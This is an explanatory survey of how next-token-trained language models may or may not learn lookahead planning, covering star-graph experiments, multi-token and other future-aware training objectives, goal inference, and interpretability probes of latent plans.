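# From next-token prediction to goal-directed planning, and how inverse reinforcement learning infers goals

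## Predictors, planners, goals and rewards

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Given a passage, it outputs a probability for each piece of text that might come next. Chatbots, coding assistants and software agents that operate web browsers are all built on such models. An agent may take dozens of steps towards an outcome the user requested, although most of its training consisted of predicting the next piece of text in a document.

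These agents raise three separate questions, which people often conflate: whether the system plans, whether it has a goal, and whether an observer can tell which goal it has. A car's navigation software plans routes, but the driver supplies the destination. A chess player may have a definite aim for the next ten moves that the opponent never works out. Keeping the questions separate requires some terms from language modelling and some from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards.

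### Training on text and generating it

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are usually fragments of words. The most common method is byte-pair encoding, but Wyatt, Joshi and Salim (2025) complain in *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* that its fragments are neither linguistically natural nor meaningful. At each step, the model takes the tokens so far and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the set of all possible tokens.

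Training lowers a single number, the next-token loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

Here $x_1, x_2, \dots$ are the tokens of a real text and $\theta$ are the model's adjustable parameters. A token adds nothing to the loss if the model gave it probability 1, about 0.7 if the probability was 0.5, and about 4.6 if it was 0.01. The formula has no term for truth, usefulness or success. The model approximates a distribution over texts, and *Large Language Models* (2026) suggests thinking of that distribution as fixed by all the text now available on Earth.

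During training, the model always gets the true earlier tokens, even where it would have guessed wrong, a procedure called teacher forcing. In use there is no true text to supply, so the model draws a token from its probabilities, the software appends that token to the context, and the model runs again on the result. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, insist on separating the two procedures, because "next-token prediction" names both and they fail in different ways. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, describe the gap between training and use in terms of what training optimises, which is the next token after a correct beginning rather than the quality of whole texts that the model writes by itself.

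A language model can also generate text by choosing the most likely token at each step instead of drawing one at random, but the result may not be the most likely text. Suppose the first token is "yes" with probability 0.6 or "no" with probability 0.4, and that "yes" has two equally likely continuations while "no" has only one. Choosing the most likely token each time produces a text that starts with "yes" and has probability 0.3, but the text that starts with "no" has probability 0.4.

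### A robot on six squares

The vocabulary of reinforcement learning fits on a small grid.

| A (start) | B | C (pays 10, run ends) |
|---|---|---|
| D (pays 2, run ends) | E | F |

A robot starts on A and moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right. Moves that do not end on C or D earn no reward. The robot's square is the *state*, each move is an *action*, and the *transition* is the rule that determines the next state. The *reward function* lists the reward for each move. States, actions, transitions and rewards together make up a Markov decision process, a model of choice in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action. The robot follows a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, for instance "on A, go right nine times in ten".

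The *discount*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. The *Q-value* of an action is the expected total discounted reward from taking that action now and following a given policy afterwards. With γ = 0.9 and a policy that takes the shortest way to C, going right from A has a Q-value of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Going down has a Q-value of 2, so going right is better even though it gives no immediate reward.

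The figure of 9 depends on what the robot does later. If its policy goes from B through E and F before reaching C, the 10 arrives two steps later and going right is worth only 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. The figure also depends on the discount. At γ = 0.1, going right is worth 1, which is less than the 2 on D. Someone has to work these numbers out, but a robot that already has them only needs to compare two of them when it is on A, because they already take later steps into account.

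### Text generation in the same terms

In text generation, the state is the context so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the context. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) described text generators as policies in this sense, and Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, build a theory of preference training on the same description. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, illustrate it with the prompt "The color of the sky". The model generates "is", then "blue". Each token fully determines the next state, so the only randomness is in the policy, which is the language model itself.

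The translation is exact, but it can mislead because a transition on the grid changes where the robot is, while appending "the door opens" to a text changes only the text. Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, an opinion paper, observes that because this transition is so trivial, all the content is in the policy, so the model serves as both the agent and a simulator of the world. Agents that hold conversations or operate software do interact with an outside world, and their natural unit of action is longer than a token. In one formulation of *ArCHer* (2024), a method for training such agents, the environment gives a reward at the end of each utterance.

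The other difficulty is that text does not come with a reward. Sun and van der Schaar treat generation as a decision process whose reward function is missing, so engineers have to supply one, from human judgements or from a program that checks answers. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) describes a setup in which every token receives zero except the special token that ends the response, which receives the score for the whole response. Rewards are not discounted, so a correct answer of 300,000 tokens receives the same reward as one of 300, as Sun and van der Schaar point out. A discount factor below 1 would favour the shorter answer. Some researchers instead treat the entire response as one action, an option that *CPGD* (2025) lists alongside the token-by-token version. This makes scoring convenient but leaves no intermediate decisions for a plan to connect.

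Ordinary next-token training uses no reward. The closest method in reinforcement learning is behaviour cloning, which fits a policy to an expert's recorded choices by raising the log-probability of each recorded action in the state where it was taken. If the states are contexts and the actions are tokens, this is the next-token objective. The experts are then the people who wrote the training text, and their goals influence the model only through their effects on what they wrote.

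### What counts as a goal, and what counts as planning

A goal is an outcome that an agent acts to bring about. Its simplest formal version is a target state, such as "be on C". A success test is a yes-or-no check that may cover the whole run, such as "reach C within four moves without touching E". A reward function grades outcomes, so a small reward now can be weighed against a large one later. Any target state can serve as a success test, and any test can serve as a reward of 1 or 0. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (2025) models problem-solving in text with this kind of reward. Converting in the other direction loses information, since "be on C" does not record how much C is worth relative to D.

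A goal can appear in the prompt as a user's instruction or in the training code as a reward, but the trained network does not necessarily act to achieve either one.

"Planning" has two senses. One is explicit search, in which a system uses a world model, a representation that predicts the results of actions. The system proposes sequences of actions, predicts where each leads, scores the outcomes and carries out the first step of the best sequence. Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of language models as a route to human-level intelligence, built his 2022 design for autonomous machines around this kind of search. Course slides from Rose-Hulman (2024) describe the design's two modes, one that goes straight from perception to action and one that reasons through the world model. A language model can also serve as the world model. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes WebDreamer, a web agent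 that simulates in words what each candidate browser action would do before choosing one.

In the other sense, called latent planning, the network looks ahead in the numerical activity between its input and output, without writing any of it out. One way to get something similar is to do the search first and then train a policy to copy the results. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) calls this compiling system 2 into system 1, after the psychologists' terms for slow and fast thinking. On the grid, a robot with 9 and 2 stored for square A moves exactly as a searching robot would.

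The word "planning" is more useful if it applies only when a system works out, for the case at hand, what an action leads to or what an outcome requires. By that definition, the robot with stored numbers isn't planning. If we swap the payments on C and D and give both robots the new list, the searching robot goes down at once, while the other keeps going right until someone recomputes its numbers. So good moves on familiar problems are weak evidence of planning, and changed problems are a better test. Even a mechanism that designers add on purpose can be hard to interpret. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* lets its model use sampled continuations, but acknowledges that on some tasks the benefit may come from the extra computation rather than from the content of the continuations.

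### Two meanings of "goal discovery"

Goal discovery has two meanings. In the first, called goal exploration, an agent finds goals to pursue. For example, without rewards, the robot could set itself the task of reaching square F, practise until it succeeds, and then pick another square. In the second, an observer discovers which goal an agent has. Inferring the goal from the agent's behaviour is called goal inference. Its most developed form is inverse reinforcement learning, which works back from observed choices to a reward function that would explain them. Reading the goal from a model's output probabilities or internal activity is called goal extraction.

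An observer sees the robot in the grid go right from A. If the robot takes shortest routes, its target could be B, C, E or F, but not D. A second move to the right leaves only C. This conclusion depends on the assumption that the robot takes shortest routes, since a robot moving at random could have taken the same path. The path also doesn't determine the size of the rewards. With γ = 0.9, it is the best path whenever the reward on C is more than about 1.11 times the reward on D, so rewards of 10 on C and 2 on D explain the behaviour no better than 100 and 50.

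Extraction looks more direct. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, give a formula that turns any next-token model into a reward function. Write $q(s,a)$ for the raw score that the model gives token $a$ in context $s$, before it converts scores into probabilities. The reward for the token is

$$r(s,a) = q(s,a) - \log \sum_{b} \exp q(s',b)$$

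where $s'$ is the context with $a$ added and $b$ runs over the tokens that could follow. For the token that ends the text, the reward is just the score. The subtracted term measures the prospects after $a$, so what remains is the part that belongs to $a$ alone. With these rewards, the model's probabilities are exactly those of an agent that trades off total reward against keeping its choices varied.

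Such a reward function exists for every model, including one with random parameters, so its existence is not evidence that a particular model has a goal in the ordinary sense. Rafailov and colleagues reach a matching result and warn that the corresponding reward function may not be smooth or well-behaved.

### Can a predictor plan?

The standard defence of prediction is a theorem of elementary probability. By the chain rule, the probability of any sequence equals the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on to the end:

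$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Bachmann and Nagarajan set out the argument that, because nothing restricts the sequences, a sufficiently expressive next-token predictor can match any source of text, including one that plans. Suppose the training texts are route records for the grid, each naming a destination and then the moves, such as "C: right right" or "D: down". After "C:" an exact predictor must give "right" probability 1, so its first move already depends on where the route ends. Blondel and colleagues explain why exact next-token probabilities in general take into account how the text could continue. Each one equals the total probability of all complete texts that begin with the context and that token, divided by the total probability of all complete texts that begin with the context.

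The argument is sound, but it shows only that the right probabilities exist, not that they are feasible to compute. There are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of 20 tokens over a vocabulary of 50,000. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) notes that computing even the probability that a text ends in "love" requires summing over every sequence that does. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) points out that finding the most likely complete text can be hard even when each next-token probability is easy to compute. *Beyond Autoregression* (2024) cites a 2021 proof by Lin and colleagues that next-token probabilities can themselves require more than polynomial computation. Writing out intermediate steps lets a predictor do more than it could in a single prediction. According to *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*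 (2026), even very simple predictors can simulate general computation if they run repeatedly on their own output.

LeCun's doubt is about practice. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he said in an April 2026 lecture that almost none of today's agentic systems can predict the outcomes of their own actions, and that choosing actions without such predictions is bad and possibly dangerous. In *AI for the Real World*, he told anneliesgamble that code and mathematics are exceptions, because reasoning in those fields is carried out by manipulating symbols. He expects that language models will never be able to handle everyday matters that need common sense and planning.

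Others blame the way the model generates text. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues object that the model must commit to one token at each step, after the same amount of computation whether the choice is easy or hard. An older complaint, which LeCun also makes, is that errors accumulate. If each token has a 1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error within 200 tokens is about 86%. This calculation assumes that there is only one correct answer and that the model can't recover from a mistake. Bachmann and Nagarajan reply that the argument is about a failure to carry out a plan. The model may still have learned the plan, they say, and software that checks the output and backtracks could recover it.

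LeCun's strongest claim, that language models are "completely incapable" of predicting consequences, is hard to reconcile with WebDreamer, which improved substantially on purely reactive agents by simulating outcomes. However, LeCun's argument focuses on the physical world, and *World Models* warns that verbal descriptions lose spatial relations, continuous motion and exact measurements. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) agrees with LeCun and attributes failures at long-horizon planning to the training objective, but its own experiment is a single controlled case from which the paper declines to generalise. Dubois disagrees, arguing that language models are a restricted kind of world model, but grants that current ones cannot do the planning LeCun has in mind.

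Both camps can accept the chain rule, but they disagree about whether training on text produces a predictor that looks ahead. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that on some simple tasks, teacher forcing prevents the model from learning to do so.

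## Why next-token training can miss lookahead, and which objectives repair it

A next-token model can fail at a task that needs planning even if it nearly always knows the right next step, because a long output gives it many chances to make a mistake. It can also fail because it never learned in training to make the choice that matters. LeCun's criticism that errors accumulate concerns the first kind of failure. But a model that errs on only 1% of tokens is already very accurate when given a correct beginning, and Bachmann and Nagarajan object that the argument assumes training can produce such a model.

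The two failures can occur separately. In a maze with a single junction, where one of two corridors leads to the exit, a program that guesses at the junction and then follows its corridor perfectly gets out half the time, whether the corridor is 5 squares long or 500. A program that always takes the correct corridor but has a 1% chance of error at each square completes 40 squares about 67% of the time and 200 squares about 13% of the time. Software that detects errors and backs up would greatly help the second program, but Bachmann and Nagarajan say that no such software can fix the first. That claim seems too strong for a maze with two corridors, because the software could try both, although the software would then be doing the planning.

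### A path through a star

To isolate the guesser's problem, Bachmann and Nagarajan devised a path-finding task. Several paths lead outward from a central node, which makes the graph look like a star. The model receives the list of edges in random order, the central node as its start, and a goal at the tip of one path. It then has to write out the nodes from start to goal. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, use a very small case with two paths of three nodes each:

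- Edges: 3→7, 6→0, 7→2, 3→6
- Start: 3. Goal: 0
- Answer: 3, 6, 0

The only decision is whether to go from 3 to 7 or to 6. The easiest way to decide is to work backward from 0, because the only edge into 0 comes from 6. Working forward would mean following 7 to 2, finding that 2 is the wrong tip, and trying the other path. Either way, the model has to work out something about the end of the answer before it writes the first step.

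Teacher forcing breaks this problem into separate predictions. When the model predicts the final 0, its input already contains the correct 3 and 6, so it can look up the edge that starts with 6 and copy the other end. The same lookup works for every later node on a path of any length, since each node beyond the centre has at most one outgoing edge. The lookup doesn't use the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

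The lookup doesn't work for the first choice, because node 3 has two outgoing edges. But this choice is only a small part of the next-token loss. Suppose each path has five nodes and there are 100 possible node names. A model that gives each name probability 1/100 has a loss of about 4.6 on each of the four nodes after the start, or 18.4 in total. Once the model has learned the lookup, its loss on the last three nodes is zero. If it splits its probability evenly between the two branches, its loss on the first node after the start is 0.69. The lookup has removed 96% of the loss without any planning.

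The remaining 4% is hard to learn from. To get the first node right, the model has to trace the whole path back from the goal, and its only feedback is the probability it gave to the correct first node. If any step is wrong, the answer is no better than a guess, so the loss doesn't reward the steps the model got right. Bachmann and Nagarajan describe this as a search. With $|C|$ candidate operations for each of $l$ steps, there are $|C|^l$ combinations, and only the correct one lowers the loss. Ten candidates and five steps give 100,000. The later nodes could have taught the model the intermediate steps, because they lie on the backward route, but the model already predicts them by lookup.

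Bachmann and Nagarajan list exceptions to this estimate. Every backward step on a star is the same operation, "find the node before this one", so a network already biased toward repeating one operation would have only $|C|$ possibilities to search. Short paths are another exception. On a three-node path, as in the example above, the right first step is the node before the goal, which they expect ordinary training to find easily.

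### What happened in the 2024 experiments

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models on the task. They trained two from scratch, GPT-Mini and Mamba. GPT-Mini is a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, while Mamba has a recurrent design. The third, GPT-2 Large, is a 2019 OpenAI model that had already learned from a large body of web text. Each run used 200,000 graphs of one fixed shape with freshly drawn node names, and the test graphs had the same shape.

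On new graphs, all three models did about as well as picking a branch at random, which succeeds with probability $1/d$ when there are $d$ branches. With five-node paths, they scored between 48.5% and 49.8% on two branches, between 19.1% and 20.2% on five, and between 8.1% and 10.3% on ten. The models had fitted their training graphs of these shapes perfectly. Training the less compute-intensive models for up to 500 passes through the data didn't help.

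Accumulated error contributed almost nothing to the failure. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied the correct first node and let GPT-Mini finish the path, its accuracy barely dropped, even on paths of length 40.

To check for the shortcut, the researchers supplied the first node of a randomly chosen branch and let the model continue. The models followed that branch to its tip at least 95.9% of the time, whether or not the goal was there, except on the star with 20 branches, where the rate was zero because the models had trouble fitting even the training data. This test alone shows only that the models had learned the lookup, since following the edges is reasonable after a wrong turn. Their first choices were no better than chance, which shows that they hadn't also learned to find the goal.

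In another experiment, they trained GPT-2 Large to output only the first node. The model had no later nodes to predict, so it couldn't learn the shortcut, but its accuracy was still about chance: 50.2% with two branches and 10.4% with ten. So the first node is hard to learn in isolation, and the shortcut is harmful because it leaves the model with only that node to learn from.

Bachmann and Nagarajan then tried two repairs. One was to reverse the answer, so that the model wrote 0, 6, 3. Every node has only one predecessor, so each step becomes a simple lookup. The other was teacherless training, in which dummy symbols replace the revealed answer in the input and the model has to predict every node from the graph alone. These are the accuracies of GPT-2 Large, in percent:

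| Branches | Nodes per path | Ordinary training | Teacherless | Reversed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 | 20 | 49.2 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 19.4 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 | 5 | 10.3 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

Reversal shows that the network can represent and learn the backward route, but the researchers had to know the trick that solves the puzzle, and most text has no such trick. Teacherless training doesn't supply one. On the five-branch star, the model's accuracy rose first on the later nodes and then on the earlier ones, which suggests that it worked out the backward route for itself. But the method was unreliable. GPT-Mini succeeded only on the smallest star and Mamba on none, usually because the models couldn't fit the training data. In his first paper on the task, *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models*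 (2024), Arvid Frydenlund also notes the inconsistency, but accepts the successes as further evidence against teacher forcing.

Beyond graph tasks, some evidence comes from three-digit addition, where the first digit of the answer can depend on carries from later digits. Bachmann and Nagarajan found that GPT-Mini learned addition from fewer examples with teacherless training than with ordinary training, and from fewer still when it wrote the sum backward.

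### Predicting several tokens at once

Multi-token prediction is a milder change. The model still sees the true earlier tokens, but it has several output heads, each of which predicts a token at a different distance. With $k$ heads, the loss that Huang and colleagues use is an average over heads and positions:

$$L_k(\theta) = -\frac{1}{kT}\sum_{m=1}^{k}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p^{(m)}_\theta(x_{t+m}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

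Here $T$ is the number of positions and $p^{(m)}_\theta$ is the probability from head $m$, which predicts the token $m$ places ahead. With $k=1$, this is the ordinary next-token loss. The heads share the rest of the network, so the distant heads influence what the shared part learns to compute. Huang and colleagues use only the first head to generate text, one token at a time as before, so any improvement has to come from training.

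On star graphs with two five-node paths, the ordinary model stayed at 50% accuracy regardless of the amount of training data, while a model with two heads reached 100% with 500,000 examples. An eight-layer transformer with 25 million parameters, trained the ordinary way on a million star graphs with five paths, got 97% of the training graphs right but only 20% of new ones, which is chance. With three heads, it got 100% of both.

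The extra head may help only by blocking the shortcut, since the revealed nodes don't determine the node two steps after the start. Huang and colleagues tested this with a task that has no such shortcut, a binary tree in which the path forks at every intermediate node, so the previous node doesn't determine the next one. Ordinary next-token training did begin to learn this task, and it improved with more data and larger models. Multi-token prediction still did better in most settings, especially when data or parameters were scarce. The comparison is less informative for large models with enough data, because they may memorise every possible tree of this size.

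The tree experiment also limits what we can conclude from the star experiment. The model made progress with the same training objective on a task that still needed lookahead. So next-token training can teach lookahead, at least on small trees, when the data doesn't offer an easier way to predict most of the answer.

Huang and colleagues also tested two puzzles. In Countdown, the model combines given numbers to reach a target. From 11, 14, 40 and 97, for example, it can make 19 as (97 − 40) / (14 − 11). In 3-SAT, it has to assign true or false to seven variables so that 45 conditions all hold. Accuracies are in percent:

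| Heads | 1 (ordinary) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 60.3 | 60.4 | 63.2 | 62.1 | 62.8 | 63.2 | 64.9 |
| 3-SAT | 10.4 | 28.2 | 69.5 | 63.1 | 82.8 | 82.0 | 87.5 |

The improvement is very large on 3-SAT but less than five points on Countdown, where a second head made almost no difference. The 3-SAT model was smaller (5.3 million parameters versus 85 million) and trained on fewer examples (50,000 versus a million), so the contrast fits the pattern from the binary tree. This evidence is only suggestive, because the puzzles differ in many other ways.

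Large developers already use multi-token prediction. Huang and colleagues list DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-Next, Nemotron 3 and MiMo-V2-Flash as models whose technical reports include it, both to speed up generation and to improve performance.

### How the second head teaches the backward step

Huang and colleagues also prove how multi-token prediction can lead a simplified transformer to work backward. The example graph reaches the model as ten tokens:

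3 7 6 0 7 2 3 6 0 3

The first eight are the four edges, and the last two are the goal and the start. The model now has to output 6. A transformer uses attention to bring information from earlier positions to the current one. Each layer does this once, and two layers are enough here.

1. In the first layer, every position retrieves the token just before it. The last position therefore gets the goal, 0. The 0 in the edge 6→0 gets 6.
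2. In the second layer, the last position uses the goal it has retrieved to search for 0 among the edges. It finds the 0 in 6→0 and reads what the first layer put there, which is 6.

The goal also appears in the ninth position, and the second layer learns to ignore that copy.

A network with only the next-token loss could represent the same two steps, but training might not find them. From the last position, the second head has to predict 0, which is always the token just before. Its prediction comes straight from the first layer, so its error adjusts only that layer and trains it to retrieve the previous token. The second layer then only has to learn the matching.

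With the next-token loss alone, the first layer learns only from the error on 6. That error reaches it through an untrained second layer that averages over all positions. The 6 is among the edges, never in the ninth position, so training pushes the first layer's attention away from the previous token. For ten-token inputs, Huang and colleagues calculate how extra attention at each distance changes the average probability of the correct answer at the start of training. The effect is negative for the previous token (proportional to 1/648 − 1/100) and positive for every greater distance (proportional to 1/648 + 1/400).

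The proof covers only three-node paths, two heads and a network with most of its usual connections removed. It assumes that the first layer learns alone and is then frozen while the second learns, although in practice both learn at once. For next-token training, it calculates only the direction of the first adjustment, which doesn't rule out a later recovery. The two-layer solution also gets the easy token wrong. After correctly writing 6, the hard token, the model outputs 6 again instead of 0. Since Bachmann and Nagarajan expected three-node paths to be easy for ordinary training, the failure here may be partly due to the simplified network.

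The eight-layer transformer gives better evidence about realistic networks. Huang and colleagues averaged its attention over 544 test graphs as it chose the first node. After training with three heads, attention concentrated on the goal, mostly in layers 3 and 4, whereas after ordinary training it concentrated on the start, in layers 7 and 8. Attention shows where a network gets information, not how it uses it, but the three-head pattern is what working backward from the goal would produce.

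### Is next-token training to blame?

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, argues that the star result reveals much less about next-token prediction than Bachmann and Nagarajan suggested. The experiments used small eight-layer transformers, each trained on 100 million freshly generated examples. With ordinary training and randomly ordered edges, they still failed, even on graphs of nine nodes, so more data did not fix the problem. But several small changes made the task learnable.

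One fix was to list the edges of each path in order from the centre outward, still mixed in with the edges of the other paths. A transformer of this kind can only pass information forward through its input, so it needs a different rule depending on which of two connected edges comes first. With the edges in order, one rule is enough. This change leaves teacher forcing, the loss and the shortcut in place, so its success is the strongest evidence against the view that teacher forcing alone causes the failure.

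Another change was to hide some of the revealed answer tokens during training, or replace them with random ones. In Frydenlund's example, the correct path is 29, 12, 6, 59, 2. If the model can't see 12, it can't look up the next node, so it has to find 6 by working back from the goal through 59. Finding 12 takes the same route plus one more step. Hiding tokens therefore creates easier versions of the hard problem, which the model can learn before the full version.

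Frydenlund concludes that models fail the original task because the revealed answers help them so much that they never have to practise the intermediate steps. Bachmann and Nagarajan also blame the loss of intermediate steps, so the two papers are closer than Frydenlund's tone suggests. They disagree about how far the problem extends. Frydenlund counts hiding tokens as a standard technique that people often combine with teacher forcing, but one could equally say that it works because it reveals less of the answer, as teacherless training does. Practice on intermediate steps would also explain the binary tree, where later forks need a shorter search than earlier ones and so automatically provide easier versions of the problem.

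These remedies work less well on larger graphs. With hidden tokens, models succeeded less often as Frydenlund increased the number of paths from two towards five or made them longer, and other changes showed the same pattern. Frydenlund fairly replies that refuting the original claim doesn't require large graphs, but they matter to anyone who wants a model that plans. A 2025 study by Saparov and colleagues, which Frydenlund discusses, also found that transformers had more trouble learning to search as graphs grew, and that having the model write out a systematic search didn't solve the problem.

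### Other ways to train on the future

Other methods also make the model account for later tokens before it commits to an earlier one. The path 29, 12, 6, 59, 2 shows how they differ when the model has just received 29.

| Method | What training requires at this point |
|---|---|
| Ordinary next-token prediction | Predict 12 |
| Multi-token prediction, three heads | Predict 12, 6 and 59 separately |
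| Future goals in the text | Write a later piece such as "6 59", then 12 |
| Predicting the order of tokens | Rank 12 above 6, 6 above 59 and 59 above 2, with all other nodes below |
| Latent lookahead, three steps | Compute three internal states that predict 12, 6 and 59, then write 12 |
| Discrete diffusion | Fill in hidden nodes anywhere on the path |

*Looking beyond the next token* (Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) changes the training text and keeps the network as it is. Its method, Trelawney, copies a piece of later text to an earlier point and places it between two marker tokens. Half of the training mixture has these insertions and the rest is unchanged. On star graphs, the inserted piece leaves out the goal, and it also leaves out the first node because that would give away the answer. After training, the model can generate text with a piece supplied by the user, with one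 it writes itself, or without one.

In tests on Llama-3.2-1B, a pretrained model with about a billion parameters, ordinary training gave 50% accuracy on five-node paths with two branches, 20% with five branches and 5% with twenty. Trelawney gave 100% in all three cases, even when the model wrote the path directly without an inserted goal. On ten-node paths with two branches, direct generation stayed near 50% after Trelawney training, but accuracy rose to 91% when the model first wrote a later piece of the path. That result required training with pieces from varying positions. When the pieces came from a fixed position, accuracy was 57%.

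Thankaraj and colleagues also tested Trelawney on a less artificial reasoning task, in which the model traces an algorithm that finds groups of mutually reachable nodes. On the largest graphs, accuracy with direct generation rose from 27% to 48%. The method also made children's stories easier to steer. When the model was told what a later sentence should be, GPT-4 as judge preferred its stories to those from an ordinary model with example prompts 76.5% of the time. When neither model was given a goal, GPT-4 chose Trelawney's stories in only 40% of comparisons, apparently because of their endings, so the method may have made stories slightly worse in that setting.

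One of Frydenlund's remedies is to train the model to predict the order of upcoming tokens. At each step, the model scores every node, and the loss penalises it unless each node on the correct path scores higher than both the later nodes on that path and all nodes off it. Early trials showed that the second condition was crucial. This ranking worked better than two simpler methods: predicting the remaining nodes as an unordered set, and giving each future node a share of the probability that shrank with distance.

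Some methods have the model predict a compressed representation of the future, usually called a latent state, instead of the future tokens. Frydenlund describes a 2024 design by Yin and colleagues in which a second network compresses the coming tokens into vectors, and the language model learns to produce matching vectors at special planning tokens. Yin and colleagues compared this design with predicting the unordered set of nodes on the path. The simpler method did nearly as well and solved the task in most cases, so on star graphs the benefit seems to come mainly from having to predict the future in some form.

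In Noci and colleagues' latent lookahead, the model feeds its own internal state back into its input several times at selected positions before it writes the next token. Training compares the resulting states with the true tokens that follow, one for each step. They report that on mazes, Sudoku and ProsQA (a set of logic questions), the method substantially outperformed both ordinary models and models that don't generate from left to right. Because the method also gives the model more computation for a difficult token, we can't tell from the scores alone how much of the gain comes from looking ahead.

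Discrete diffusion models start with hidden tokens and fill them in over several rounds, in any order, so they could write 59 before 12. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) applies them to the star task and reports that they exploit an asymmetry in such problems. On a star, many edges lead out of the centre but only one leads into any later node, so a model that can start at the goal never faces the difficult choice of which edge to take from the centre. Earlier results with related models were more modest. According to Frydenlund, models that fill in several positions at once had limited success, and one that could read its input in both directions solved the task on small graphs.

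### From star graphs to large pretrained models

The star experiments show that a network can have the capacity for the right method, fit its training data perfectly and still not learn the method, because there is an easier way to lower the loss on that data. They don't show how often this happens with ordinary text. Bachmann and Nagarajan say they can't tell whether the failure carries over to everyday text generation, and they didn't test very large models.

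Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that fiction contains the same trap. In their example, Bob turns against his friend Alex, and the reader later learns that Bob was a double agent who failed on purpose. The author has to plan this explanation before writing the betrayal. During training, the model has already seen the betrayal when it predicts the explanation, so it can fit the explanation without learning to plan for it. They conjecture that such a model would write arbitrary twists and then contrive reasons for them. Frydenlund points out that they offered no experiment to support this. Stories also differ from star graphs in that a novelist usually leaves hints, while the graph's nodes are named with random numbers, so nothing about 12 suggests that it leads to 2.

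Written reasoning also changes the task, because a model that can write "0, 6, 3" as notes before it answers gets the same benefit as reversing the answer. Bachmann and Nagarajan accept this and say their result concerns models that have to choose the first node without such notes. Current reasoning models write notes, often after reinforcement learning has rewarded them for correct answers, so a star-graph failure in a single prediction may not carry over to them.

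Model size also matters. Thankaraj and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-3B the same ordinary next-token training, and it perfectly solved five-node paths with two and with five branches, where the 1B model had performed at chance. But it scored 5% with twenty branches and 50% on ten-node paths with two branches, which is no better than guessing. They speculate that larger models get better at computing information early that later tokens will need. Pretraining could also explain the improvement. Bachmann and Nagarajan had warned that a model might solve the star because it had already seen path-finding worked out step by step, and a test on stars alone can't separate the two explanations.

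## Evidence of planning inside language models

Researchers examine a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute between input and output, because a correct answer alone doesn't show that the model looked ahead. They look for activations that represent a word the model will write later, and they check whether that representation affects the words written before it.

The choice between "a" and "an" provides a simple test of planning. In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", the model has to write "an" before "accountant", but "an" is correct only because "accountant" starts with a vowel sound. To choose "an" for that reason, the model has to take the noun into account one step early.

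### Why decoding a later word is not enough

The easiest way to look for a plan is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts something the model will write later from its activations at one position. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the later text. But Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that this test of planning is too weak. If a model only ever outputs 0, 2, 4, 6, ..., a probe can predict its tokens far ahead, although the task needs no planning. Probes can also detect information that the model never uses.

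Hanna and Ameisen used children's stories to show the problem, following a 2025 study by Dong and colleagues that had treated successful probing as a sign of planning. They gave models the first sentence of a story and asked for a second sentence that introduced an animal. A probe at the last token of the prompt predicted which of four common animals would appear. It scored between 0.6 and 0.7, out of a perfect 1, at nearly every layer of Llama-3-8B.

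They then took pairs of prompts that led to different animals and copied the activations at that last token, at every layer, from the first run into the second. If those activations had determined the animal, the second story should have contained the first story's animal. That happened in fewer than 10% of cases, and usually the animal didn't change at all. Unlike a probe, this intervention tests whether the model uses the information. The result doesn't rule out planning, since the model may also have represented the animal elsewhere. But the sentences gave little sign of preparation either, since "a small, curious fox" would read just as well with a different animal.

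In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) deliberately use the looser standard, counting any decodable information about upcoming text as planning. They reconstructed the next paragraph of a text from the activations of a three-billion-parameter Llama model at the preceding paragraph break. On a similarity scale where a blind guess scored 0.20 and regenerating the paragraph from the full context scored 0.82, their trained decoder scored 0.55. A model shown the first five tokens of the paragraph scored 0.50. The decoder recovered the general subject much better than the details. This is weak evidence of planning in a stricter sense, because a model that has just read a question about kidney disease would have that subject in its activations even if it weren't planning.

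### Two conditions for a plan

Hanna and Ameisen count a representation as a plan only if it meets two conditions. It must cause the model to write a particular word or concept later than the next token (*forward planning*), and the same representation must also cause the model to write a context that suits that word (*backward planning*).

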